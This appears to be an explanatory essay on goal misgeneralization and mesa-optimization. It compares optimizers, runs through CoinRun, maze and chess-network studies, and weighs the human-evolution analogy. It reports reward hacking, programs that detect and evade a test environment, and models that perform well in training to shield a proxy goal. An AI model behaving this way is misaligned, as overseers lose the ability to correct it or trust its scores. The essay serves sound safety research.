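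This matters for goals because an early proxy could become permanent. Carlsmith describes a model that acquires a long-term proxy goal because it helps in training. Later, the model learns enough about its situation to perform well in order to protect that goal from change. It then gets high scores whatever its goal is, so training does little to correct the goal. Carlsmith suggests testing models before they reach this point, using situations that separate the intended goal from likely proxies, but notes that developers may not think of every proxy or know when a model has reached that point.

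The evidence on path dependence is mixed. In his talk, Hubinger cites experiments in which several copies of the language model BERT, trained on the same data, sometimes generalized very differently. Reinforcement learning runs can also succeed or fail depending only on the random seed. Two other findings suggest low path dependence. In "grokking", a network answers new arithmetic problems poorly for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD resembles a random draw of weights. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence, while Carlsmith guesses that the path matters and thinks scheming is more likely if it does.

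Part of the disagreement comes from using one term for several things. Carlsmith distinguishes sensitivity to the starting weights, sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate, and the effect of having to build a system step by step. A process could be insensitive to its starting weights and still unable to reach some systems because it has to build them gradually.

For the same reason, the optimizer could matter even if path dependence were low. In the door example, gradient descent and the method that uses only signs each give the same answer every time they start from zero, but their answers differ. Experiments that repeat one training method with different random seeds therefore can't show whether a different optimizer would produce the same goals.

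### What the stall implies about safety

An optimizer's possible effects on goals point in different directions, and their sizes are unknown. But two assumptions are enough to conclude that GP on its own has not produced a system that could pursue a goal dangerously in a complicated environment. The first is that such a system must be able to predict the results of its actions and adjust its plans when something goes wrong. The second is that GP on its own has not found programs with anything like that ability.

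GP would therefore not have produced dangerous goal-pursuing programs, whether or not it is biased towards unintended goals. In Hubinger and colleagues' model, f(x) is the amount of optimization needed to build an inner search procedure of a given strength. If f(x) exceeds the total training budget P, the optimizer can't build the procedure, however useful it would be.

GP might give capable programs safe goals, or it might give them dangerous ones. As long as GP produces no capable programs, we would see no dangerous goals under either hypothesis, so their absence shouldn't change our confidence in either one.

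GP's clean record is therefore not evidence that it is a safe way to build powerful AI. It is also not evidence that gradient descent is especially prone to unintended goals, because gradient descent has produced far more systems capable enough to have them. A fair comparison would need systems of similar ability, trained on the same task with different optimizers.

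## What unintended goals have appeared in evolved and in gradient-trained systems?

Most studies of unintended goals have used only one kind of optimizer, so comparisons between optimizers have to rely on experiments with different tasks and systems. The studies also use the word "goal" in two ways. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal-like behaviour from internally represented goals, which include an explicit reward model inside the system and any learned representation with a similar function. The distinction matters in practice because if a system plans towards a wrong goal that it represents internally, giving it a better model of the world can make it better at reaching that goal.

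### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps, using PPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

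The agent still collected many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and pits, which could explain the whole difference. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Shah and colleagues trained agents with another gradient-based method and then made the coin invisible. The average score hardly changed, so the agents evidently weren't using the coin to decide where to go.

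Langosco and colleagues found that their agent had learned two different proxies. PPO trains an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor behaved as if the goal were to go right, while the critic's predictions fit a goal of being at the wall.

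Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied whether a CoinRun agent could avoid the problem by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their results suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. So "the agent wants to go right" accurately summarises its behaviour but may not describe anything stored in the network.

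Once researchers know about such a proxy, they can often remove it with little effort. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In their version, Shah and colleagues placed the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agents learned to find coins everywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used unlabelled images from the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose between them, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

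### Other proxies

Proxies can be harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and repeated this with larger and larger regions. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer marked the cheese's exact location during training.

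A useful step towards the intended goal can also become a proxy. In a third environment, the agent earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main difficulty. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used a similar environment with at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys had probably collected more than it needed. The paper found that choosing training levels adversarially, to expose the agent's weaknesses, helps reduce such failures.

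In two of the cases that Shah and colleagues studied, the agent's own success created the unfamiliar situation. One agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no points. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem.

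The other agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It kept learning throughout, with no separate test phase. As it got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, it drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

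All these agents behaved as if they had an unintended goal, but their behaviour doesn't show whether they represented one. Langosco and colleagues used scripted paths to test a statistical method for judging whether an agent was heading for a particular square or following a fixed rule based only on what was directly in front of it. The method gave a path to the wrong square a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and gave a path that wandered until it met a memorized route a probability of about 7%. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. But it would class an agent that looked up the correct step from every square in a table as goal-directed just as easily as one that planned, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

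### Do unintended preferences form a consistent pattern?

An agent that heads for the wrong object in one maze could still behave erratically in others. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for a consistent pattern across 108 agents trained with PPO. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained a second time with a different object. They tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

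They then tried to summarize each agent's choices by giving every object a single score, s. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the model predicts that the agent will choose A about 73% of the time. For pairs not used to calculate the scores, it correctly predicted the more common choice in 89.73% of cases. Training hadn't required such consistency, because these agents trained in mazes with only one object.

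The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. After the second stage of training, the agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than it otherwise would have. As a result, reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from that history. These results support the concern that an early proxy can persist through later training, at least in small maze agents.

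The scores describe choices. They don't locate a ranking inside the network or give a general rule about which features gradient descent favours. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour, 89% of the time. Both groups used PPO and convolutional networks, a standard design for images, so the broad type of optimizer can't explain the difference.

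### Evidence from language models

Testing language models for goal misgeneralization is harder because they can pick up a goal from a prompt as well as from training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a computer asking for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. The examples were consistent with both asking for whatever is missing and always asking something first. Because the model's weights didn't change during the test, this ambiguity came from the examples in the prompt rather than from a reward used in training.

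InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, may be another case of goal misgeneralization. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, perhaps because its training included few harmful questions and it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. If they preferred harmful but informative answers, then training rewarded such answers, and the case isn't goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

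Newer work on language-model agents often studies goals that developers set in a prompt. *Technical Report* (2025) tested whether agents drifted from such a goal over long interactions, some with more than 140,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Some agents spent a phase of the simulation on a different, instrumental goal. After longer phases, the goals they stated at the end differed more from the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a drifted goal in 240 runs, but the same model also classified the answers. These results show how well agents keep a goal from a prompt and don't show which goals training gives them.

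A second approach looks inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which are small models trained to read information from another network's internal values. Probes can help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. An agent that walks away from its target may have another goal, or it may represent the target as being somewhere else, and comparing its actions only with the real map would not show which.

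Clear cases of current language-model agents misgeneralizing a goal from training still seem scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the CoinRun agent as its example of goal misgeneralization, four years after Langosco and colleagues published the result.

### Networks that learned to plan

Gradient descent can produce some of the machinery that a mesa-optimizer needs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine also searches explicitly through possible moves, but the network has to suggest a move in a single pass. The paper focuses on puzzles with one best line of play, where rules of thumb are unlikely to be enough.

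They found three kinds of evidence for look-ahead:

- Altering the network's internal values on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on its output.
- Some parts of the network carried information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones.
- A simple probe could read off the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles in which the network seems to find the solution and then lose it before its final output, and concluded that learned general preferences about moves override the look-ahead in these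 cases. The network therefore combines something like search with the rules of thumb that critics of the mesa-optimization argument expected.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found more complete evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto target squares. Planning is useful because a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers hadn't given it a model of how the game works or a search procedure. The researchers used probes to find plans inside the network and watched them form. When they altered a plan, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The agent's learned method resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Plans appeared at about the same stage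 of training as the agent began to do better when given extra time to compute.

These studies show that gradient descent can produce internal planning without anyone building it in. The plans were for good chess moves and solved puzzles, so they aren't evidence of an unintended goal. It is also unclear whether either network represents its objective separately from its plans, as the definition of a mesa-optimizer requires. In CoinRun, the agent's behaviour showed an unintended goal, but internal planning has not been demonstrated.

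### Evolved reward functions

Evolutionary searches have produced explicit inner goals, but in systems that researchers designed to have them. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let evolution shape how individuals evaluated situations, and these evaluations guided each individual's learning during its lifetime. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes this as evolving secondary rewards, signals that predict a more basic reward such as food. Singh, Lewis and Barto instead asked which basic reward would make a learning agent most successful.

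In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't raise fitness directly, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. It became hungry again one step after eating, while a drink kept thirst away for ten steps on average.

The agent didn't see its fitness score. It learned from a separate reward that depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such rewards, and this one led to the highest fitness:

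| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward is 0.04 lower on each step when the agent is both hungry and thirsty than when it is only hungry, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. A drink therefore avoids about 0.4 in penalties over the next ten steps. Without the penalty, the agent would have to discover that drinking matters only because it makes eating possible later. Every reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. However, agents penalized too heavily for thirst spent too little time eating.

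So the best inner goal differed from the goal of the search that selected it, much as people value food and love for more than their effect on the number of descendants. This difference could also change behaviour in a new situation. If there were no food, the agent would still have a reason to go to the water, because drinking would reduce its penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 per step, even though it could not increase its fitness.

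Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 follow-up by the same three researchers and Jonathan Sorg to show that this can happen more generally. Agents with limited experience or computing power often achieve more of the true reward when they learn from a proxy, so an inner goal that differs from the outer one can be an advantage rather than a defect in training.

Singh and colleagues described their work in evolutionary terms, but they searched by trying every reward on their list. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used GP to search for rewards in the same environment. Each candidate was a small program that calculated the reward, and its fitness was the average success of agents that learned from it. The search used PushGP, an earlier version of the system later compared with GPT-4o on programming tasks.

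With hunger and thirst as inputs, GP found a better reward than the exhaustive search had, because it wasn't limited to a fixed list of values. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly. Adding two or four irrelevant random numbers slowed the search relatively little. The task suited GP because a very short program can define a goal, while the agent's ordinary learning algorithm handles the harder problem of learning how to achieve it. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) is the longer journal account of this work.

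ES has also produced inner objectives for gradient descent. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) used ES to evolve a loss function, which a simulated robot then minimized by gradient descent as it learned to move. On several tasks, the robots learned faster with the evolved loss than with PPO, even though the loss no longer took the true reward as an input. In one task, the robot had to find out whether to hop forwards or backwards, and the evolved loss made it try both directions first. This lowered its immediate reward but improved its final performance.

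The evolved loss was less reliable outside the conditions it had evolved for. One version evolved for training runs of 128 updates. When training continued well past that point, the robot's performance declined and eventually collapsed. An evolved objective can therefore stop guiding an agent well outside its original range, although this result alone doesn't show that the robot was competently pursuing something else. The researchers solved the problem by also evolving the loss on robots that had already done some training.

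In all three projects, the agent or its learning algorithm contains an explicit objective, which is stronger evidence of a represented goal than anything in the CoinRun experiments. But the researchers built in a place for that objective. The projects show that search can fill that place with something other than the outer goal, but they don't show that evolution would create it on its own.

### Evolved programs that exploited their tests

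The best-known surprises from evolution are cases of reward hacking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who had evolved programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one, Karl Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over.

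Several examples come from GenProg, which uses GP to repair faulty software and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. For a sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave every candidate full marks. When a researcher limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping used none.

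As with the program that scheduled only one transaction, the search did the reward hacking, and the finished programs needed no inner goal. The program that deleted the answers also gave competing programs the same perfect score, which would be odd if it were trying to win. Separate experiments would be needed to show whether ES and GRPO exploit flawed scores to different degrees on the same language model.

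One anecdote looks much more like deliberate deception. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. The system paused after each mutation, tested the mutant in a separate environment, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rate still began to rise. The programs had evolved to recognize the test environment's inputs and stop copying themselves in response.

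Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Some tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

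A program can behave like this without representing the test or aiming to avoid it. It only needs an instruction to stop when it reads a particular input. Selection deleted the programs that lacked this response. Behaving differently under test can therefore defeat the test, but it isn't enough to show that a system is scheming, whichever optimizer produced it.

Another anecdote resembles CoinRun more closely. Researchers evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks ignored most of their senses. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its response after each reward or punishment. The researchers fixed the problem by randomizing the order. As in CoinRun, the score rewarded the right outcome but the training situations allowed a shortcut. But in a random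 sequence, the alternating rule would be right only about half the time, which would look like incompetence rather than skilful pursuit of another goal.

### Can goal misgeneralization occur without gradients?

Shah and colleagues built a small example that uses no gradients. An assistant tries to learn how Alice chooses flights by searching for weights on cost, number of stops and night travel that explain her past choices. It then books the flight that scores highest. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. But in the examples, she always chose the non-stop flight, and the weights 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices just as well.

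Suppose the assistant learns the second set of weights and must choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime one with a cost of 4 and a night one with a cost of 9. The daytime flight scores −4 and the night flight −12 under Alice's weights, but they score 4 and 11 under the learned weights, so the assistant books the expensive night flight. The assistant explicitly represents the wrong goal and searches for the action that best achieves it, although its designers built in both the search and the place for the weights.

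*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a more general result that applies to a broad range of training methods. If a training environment fits two substantially different goals equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. The proof does not establish how likely this is with any particular optimizer.

### Comparing the evidence

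| Case | Optimizer | What happened | Does the system represent a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, mazes, keys and chests | Gradient descent | Skilful pursuit of a proxy | Not shown |
| Chess and Sokoban networks | Gradient descent | Planning towards the intended goal | They represent future moves or plans; a separate objective is not shown |
| Thirst penalty | Exhaustive search, GP | Inner reward differs from fitness | Yes, in a slot that researchers built |
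| Evolved loss function | ES, then gradient descent | Inner loss differs from the true reward | Yes, in a slot that researchers built |
| Flight assistant | Plain search | Prefers expensive night flights | Yes, in a slot that researchers built |
| GenProg | GP | Exploits flawed tests | No sign of one |
| Self-copying programs | Evolution | Stop copying when tested | No sign of one |

The number of cases on each side is weak evidence about which optimizer is more likely to produce unintended goals. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking stories from 90 submissions. Neither collection gives a failure rate. The systems also differ in ability, and most of the evolved programs in the anecdotes performed only one narrow task.

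Nobody seems to have published the most useful experiment here, a test for goal misgeneralization in agents trained by ES or by a GA. The closest comparison is in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, where a simulated four-legged robot was trained only with targets to its right, then tested with targets to its left. A gradient-trained agent that was supposed to adapt to new tasks still walked right, though more slowly. A robot that learned from scratch with the evolved loss reached the targets on the left. But only the first agent carried over habits from earlier training, so the difference can't be credited to ES.

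A direct test looks feasible, because researchers have used evolution strategies and genetic algorithms to train networks with millions of weights to play Atari games from images. They could train the same network on CoinRun by each method, with the coin always at the right, then move the coin and compare agents of equal skill.

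## Does the human case show what gradient descent will produce?

Biological evolution is the only search by selection that has produced a general intelligence. People who expect advanced AI to acquire unintended goals therefore often point to humans. Natural selection favoured traits that spread our ancestors' genes, yet humans care about many things besides spreading their genes.

### The argument from evolution

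Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this argument at the centre of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book's online supplement, starts with squirrels. A squirrel that hides nuts is more likely to survive the winter and breed in spring. In principle, it could hide nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, but that would take a brain that understands winter, food, mating and the links between them. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved such a brain, so selection gave them an urge to hide nuts instead.

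Human appetites have a similar history. Sweet foods were usually nutritious in our ancestors' environment, and linking a taste to pleasure takes much simpler genes than encoding a concept of nutrition. Today, some of the tastiest foods are bad for us. Similarly, the sex drive no longer reliably leads to reproduction. Scott Alexander adds in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that understanding this history doesn't change what people want. They know why they have a sex drive and use contraception anyway.

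Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, because it strengthens whatever most easily improves a model's behaviour right away, even an unintended drive. They suggest that chatbots have acquired an urge to flatter, like a squirrel's urge to hide nuts. But this example is ambiguous, like InstructGPT's advice on stealing, because the training reward itself may have favoured flattery.

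Soares separated two claims in an earlier essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The first is that humans don't optimize for inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism passes on its genes through its own offspring and through relatives who share them. As a test, Soares asks whether you would agree to die if your atoms became a machine that spread your genes as effectively as possible. A true fitness maximizer would be delighted to. The second claim is that if an AI cared about human values only as much as humans care about genetic fitness, the future would go badly. Soares believes both claims but considers only the first uncontroversial.

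### Evolution selected a learner

The main objection is that natural selection never acted directly on anyone's values. It influenced them through a longer process:

1. Selection makes some genes more common than others.
2. The genes build a brain that can learn, with innate rewards such as the pleasure of sweet food.
3. The brain learns from experience, and the person comes to value particular people, activities and ideas.
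4. The person dies. Their children inherit genes but have to learn their own values, partly from the people around them.

When developers train a neural network, they write the learning procedure and choose the reward themselves. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, lines up the parts like this:

| Role | In humans | In AI |
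|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what has been learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

Natural selection acts on the first row, while gradient descent acts on the second.

Steven Byrnes had made a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), with engineers in place of evolution and a training run in place of a lifetime. Byrnes also argued that developers were unlikely to copy evolution by searching for a learning algorithm automatically. Automated search works best for things that are quick to test and too complicated to design by hand, such as a program that recognizes trucks. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run, and they rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them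 by hand.

Pope uses this distinction to explain why people like ice cream, one of Yudkowsky's examples. When someone eats ice cream, innate circuits respond to the sugar and fat, which makes the person more inclined to seek it out. Without that reward, the preference wouldn't form. Pope's lesson for AI is simply that developers shouldn't reward bad behaviour. He admits that this isn't easy, partly because developers often use a learned reward function whose exact shape they don't know.

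The distinction also changes what we can learn from comparing ancient and modern humans. The CoinRun agent kept the same weights when researchers moved the coin, so its failure shows how one trained system behaved in a new situation. But a person born today has never lived in the ancestral environment, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs that used similar code and different data. We should expect two such runs to differ more than one system does when its surroundings change. Pope concludes that treating human prehistory as our "training" makes AI look less predictable than it is.

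### A small genome, one score per life and no concept of fitness

Even if evolution had acted on values more directly, the genome had little room to specify them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the numbers themselves in another part of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome has about three billion bases. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. A brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 connections. Gradient descent can adjust every weight in Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024. At 16 bits each, those weights take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

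Selection also gains information slowly. An organism's reproductive success is in effect a single score for its whole life, which doesn't show which meal, friendship or habit made the difference. If one child in eight survives to have children, selection can narrow the possibilities by at most a factor of eight, or three bits. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise put the limit for our ancestors at a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight after each batch of data.

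A third difference is that the genome can't refer to learned concepts such as "death" or "my family" by their location in the brain, because that location isn't predictable, as Turner (2022) points out in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Genes can wire up a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. But a circuit that checked a fixed place for the concept of a person would probably miss it in people blind from birth, whose brains develop quite differently, yet who also care about others. Turner infers that genes supply fairly simple rewards and a way of learning, and that most human values grow out of these.

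Readers of the essay replied that evolution has ways around this problem. Animals had internal signals for states such as hunger long before complex brains existed, and genes could connect new learning circuits to those signals. A crude innate detector can also pick out the right thing if it operates at the right age. For example, a duckling learns to follow the first large moving object it sees, which is usually its mother but can be a person. These mechanisms let genes specify more than raw sensations, though still only through proxies.

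Even such tricks could not make our ancestors care about genetic fitness itself, because none of them had any concept of it. Yudkowsky noted in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, that a brain had first represented the idea of natural selection less than two centuries earlier. Selection can only favour differences that exist, and if nobody in a population can think about genetic fitness, nobody can care about it more than anyone else does.

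Language models learn in a different order. Pretraining on human text gives them concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers reward them for acting on those concepts. This removes one reason for the human mismatch, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's goals will be based on the right concept. A pretrained model understands "do what is really helpful" and "do what makes people say you're helpful", and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same training data can fit both.

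### Does the objection make the human case irrelevant?

Pope later went further and argued that evolution offers no evidence about a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that makes its safety training inadequate. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argued that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, we would surely be more optimistic about AI, so the actual history must make us at least slightly less optimistic.

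This is correct as a point about probability, but it leaves open how much less. Suppose we start out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely, the first that training usually instils the intended goal and the second that it usually doesn't. Suppose also that the second hypothesis made the human mismatch certain. If evolution's handicaps made the mismatch 90% likely even on the first hypothesis, seeing it raises the probability of the second only from 50% to 53%. If the mismatch was only 20% likely on the first hypothesis, the probability of the second rises to 83%. The differences between evolution and gradient descent push us towards the smaller update.

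Mowshowitz also argues that Pope's point about separate training runs is a reason for concern. If modern humans differ from their ancestors because they learned from new data, then a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training. Developers keep changing those details as they build more capable models, so the next model may not have the same goals. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the objection shows that AI will be safe. But the question then becomes how stable goals are when training changes, and the human genome provides little evidence about that.

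Yudkowsky and Soares accept many of the differences and think that some of them make matters worse. In ancestral groups, people who seemed to be good friends had an advantage. The genome could not hold complete instructions for faking friendship, so genes that made people real friends were a simple solution. Selection sometimes produced real honesty for a similar reason, since people had to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. A model trained by gradient descent can hold a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could imitate friendship convincingly without the feelings behind it.

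The genome's small size could therefore have made human values both kinder and cruder. But this argument rests on a guess about why friendship evolved, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that biologists have no complete theory of why it did. Most species had equally small genomes and didn't become friendly. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs. It is also unclear how much the optimizer contributes. Pope has no strong expectation about whether evolution or gradient descent would find simpler functions if both trained the same kind of network, and thinks the genome's indirect role matters more.

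### Have humans really failed?

Some critics deny that humans are a failure by evolution's standard. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and finds that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually destroyed the drive to reproduce, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that lost interest in having children. Nobody has found any, although we would not exist to look for them if our own ancestors had failed in this way.

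Commenters replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose that carriers of a gene always have 10% more offspring than everyone else, but the gene also harms the whole group, so that once everyone has it, each generation is only 88% as large as the last. The gene still spreads to everyone, and then the population shrinks towards extinction. Judged by relative frequency, most people do much less than they could to spread their genes; few men, for example, try to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

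Others think evolution's target is broader than DNA. Katja Grace's essay *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) calls humans "weirdly aligned" with natural selection, which in its broadest sense isn't about genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that selection acts on heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. Most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, which is at least partly what selection favours. Soares replies that parents would still love their children even if the children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. Whether that counts as abandoning evolution's goal depends on whether the goal was to spread DNA or to leave successors of any kind, and our ancestors' history is consistent with both.

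Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) argues instead that evolution selected for traits such as enjoying food, wanting sex and caring for children, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Humans still have these traits and act on them, so if the analogy holds, AIs should mostly do what training selected them to do. That would be reassuring only if training selected for the right things, and it can also select for flattery when people give flattering answers high ratings.

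The human case can be judged a partial success. One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* observed that people have far more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. Cannell is right that a mismatch between a system's goals and its training objective need not reduce its score on that objective to zero. But reliable contraception has been common for only a few generations, so today's population doesn't show how the mismatch will turn out.

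### Where language models have two levels

Gradient descent acts directly on a model's weights, but those weights also determine how the model learns from a prompt, which is called in-context learning. Language models therefore have something like the two levels of the human case. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares training to evolution, and in-context learning to learning within a lifetime. Under certain assumptions, natural selection also resembles gradient descent, because it changes a trait, on average, in the direction of the fitness gradient.

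On this reading, a conversation could give a model an aim that nobody rewarded in training. Gopher did something similar when it inferred from ten examples that it should always ask a question first. A model also loses what it learns in context when the conversation ends, unless it keeps notes, much as most of a person's knowledge dies with them.

Humans and models differ greatly, however, in how often the inner process updates relative to the outer one. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes more than a billion by the age of 20, while selection acts once per generation and cannot correct a bad habit during a person's life. Gradient descent changes a model after every batch of conversations or tasks, and developers can stop a run at any time. Pope considers the billionfold imbalance essential to the human case and doubts that any sensible developer would reproduce it. Mowshowitz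 asks why the ratio has to be in the billions, since the inner process only has to be better than the outer one at the things that matter. Agents that work for long periods and store what they learn would be closer to the human pattern, even with a smaller ratio.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining resembles evolution in that its feedback is often coarse. Methods such as GRPO often give a single score to a whole answer, which may include thousands of words of reasoning, so the score doesn't show which steps were useful. But backpropagation still turns that score into a correction for each weight, and training continues from the corrected model, whereas a newborn has to start learning from scratch. This stage is therefore more like a person learning from rewards than a species evolving.

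A person's lifetime may be the better comparison, but it doesn't show that goals will match rewards. Suppose a button would stimulate your brain's reward system as strongly as possible but kill someone you love. Most people would refuse to press it, because they care more about what they have learned to love than about the reward that helped them learn to love it. This is a mismatch for a designer who wanted reward maximizers, but a fairly predictable one. For example, someone who grew up happily with dogs and later became very powerful would probably still want dogs to exist.

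### Which conclusions carry over to AI?

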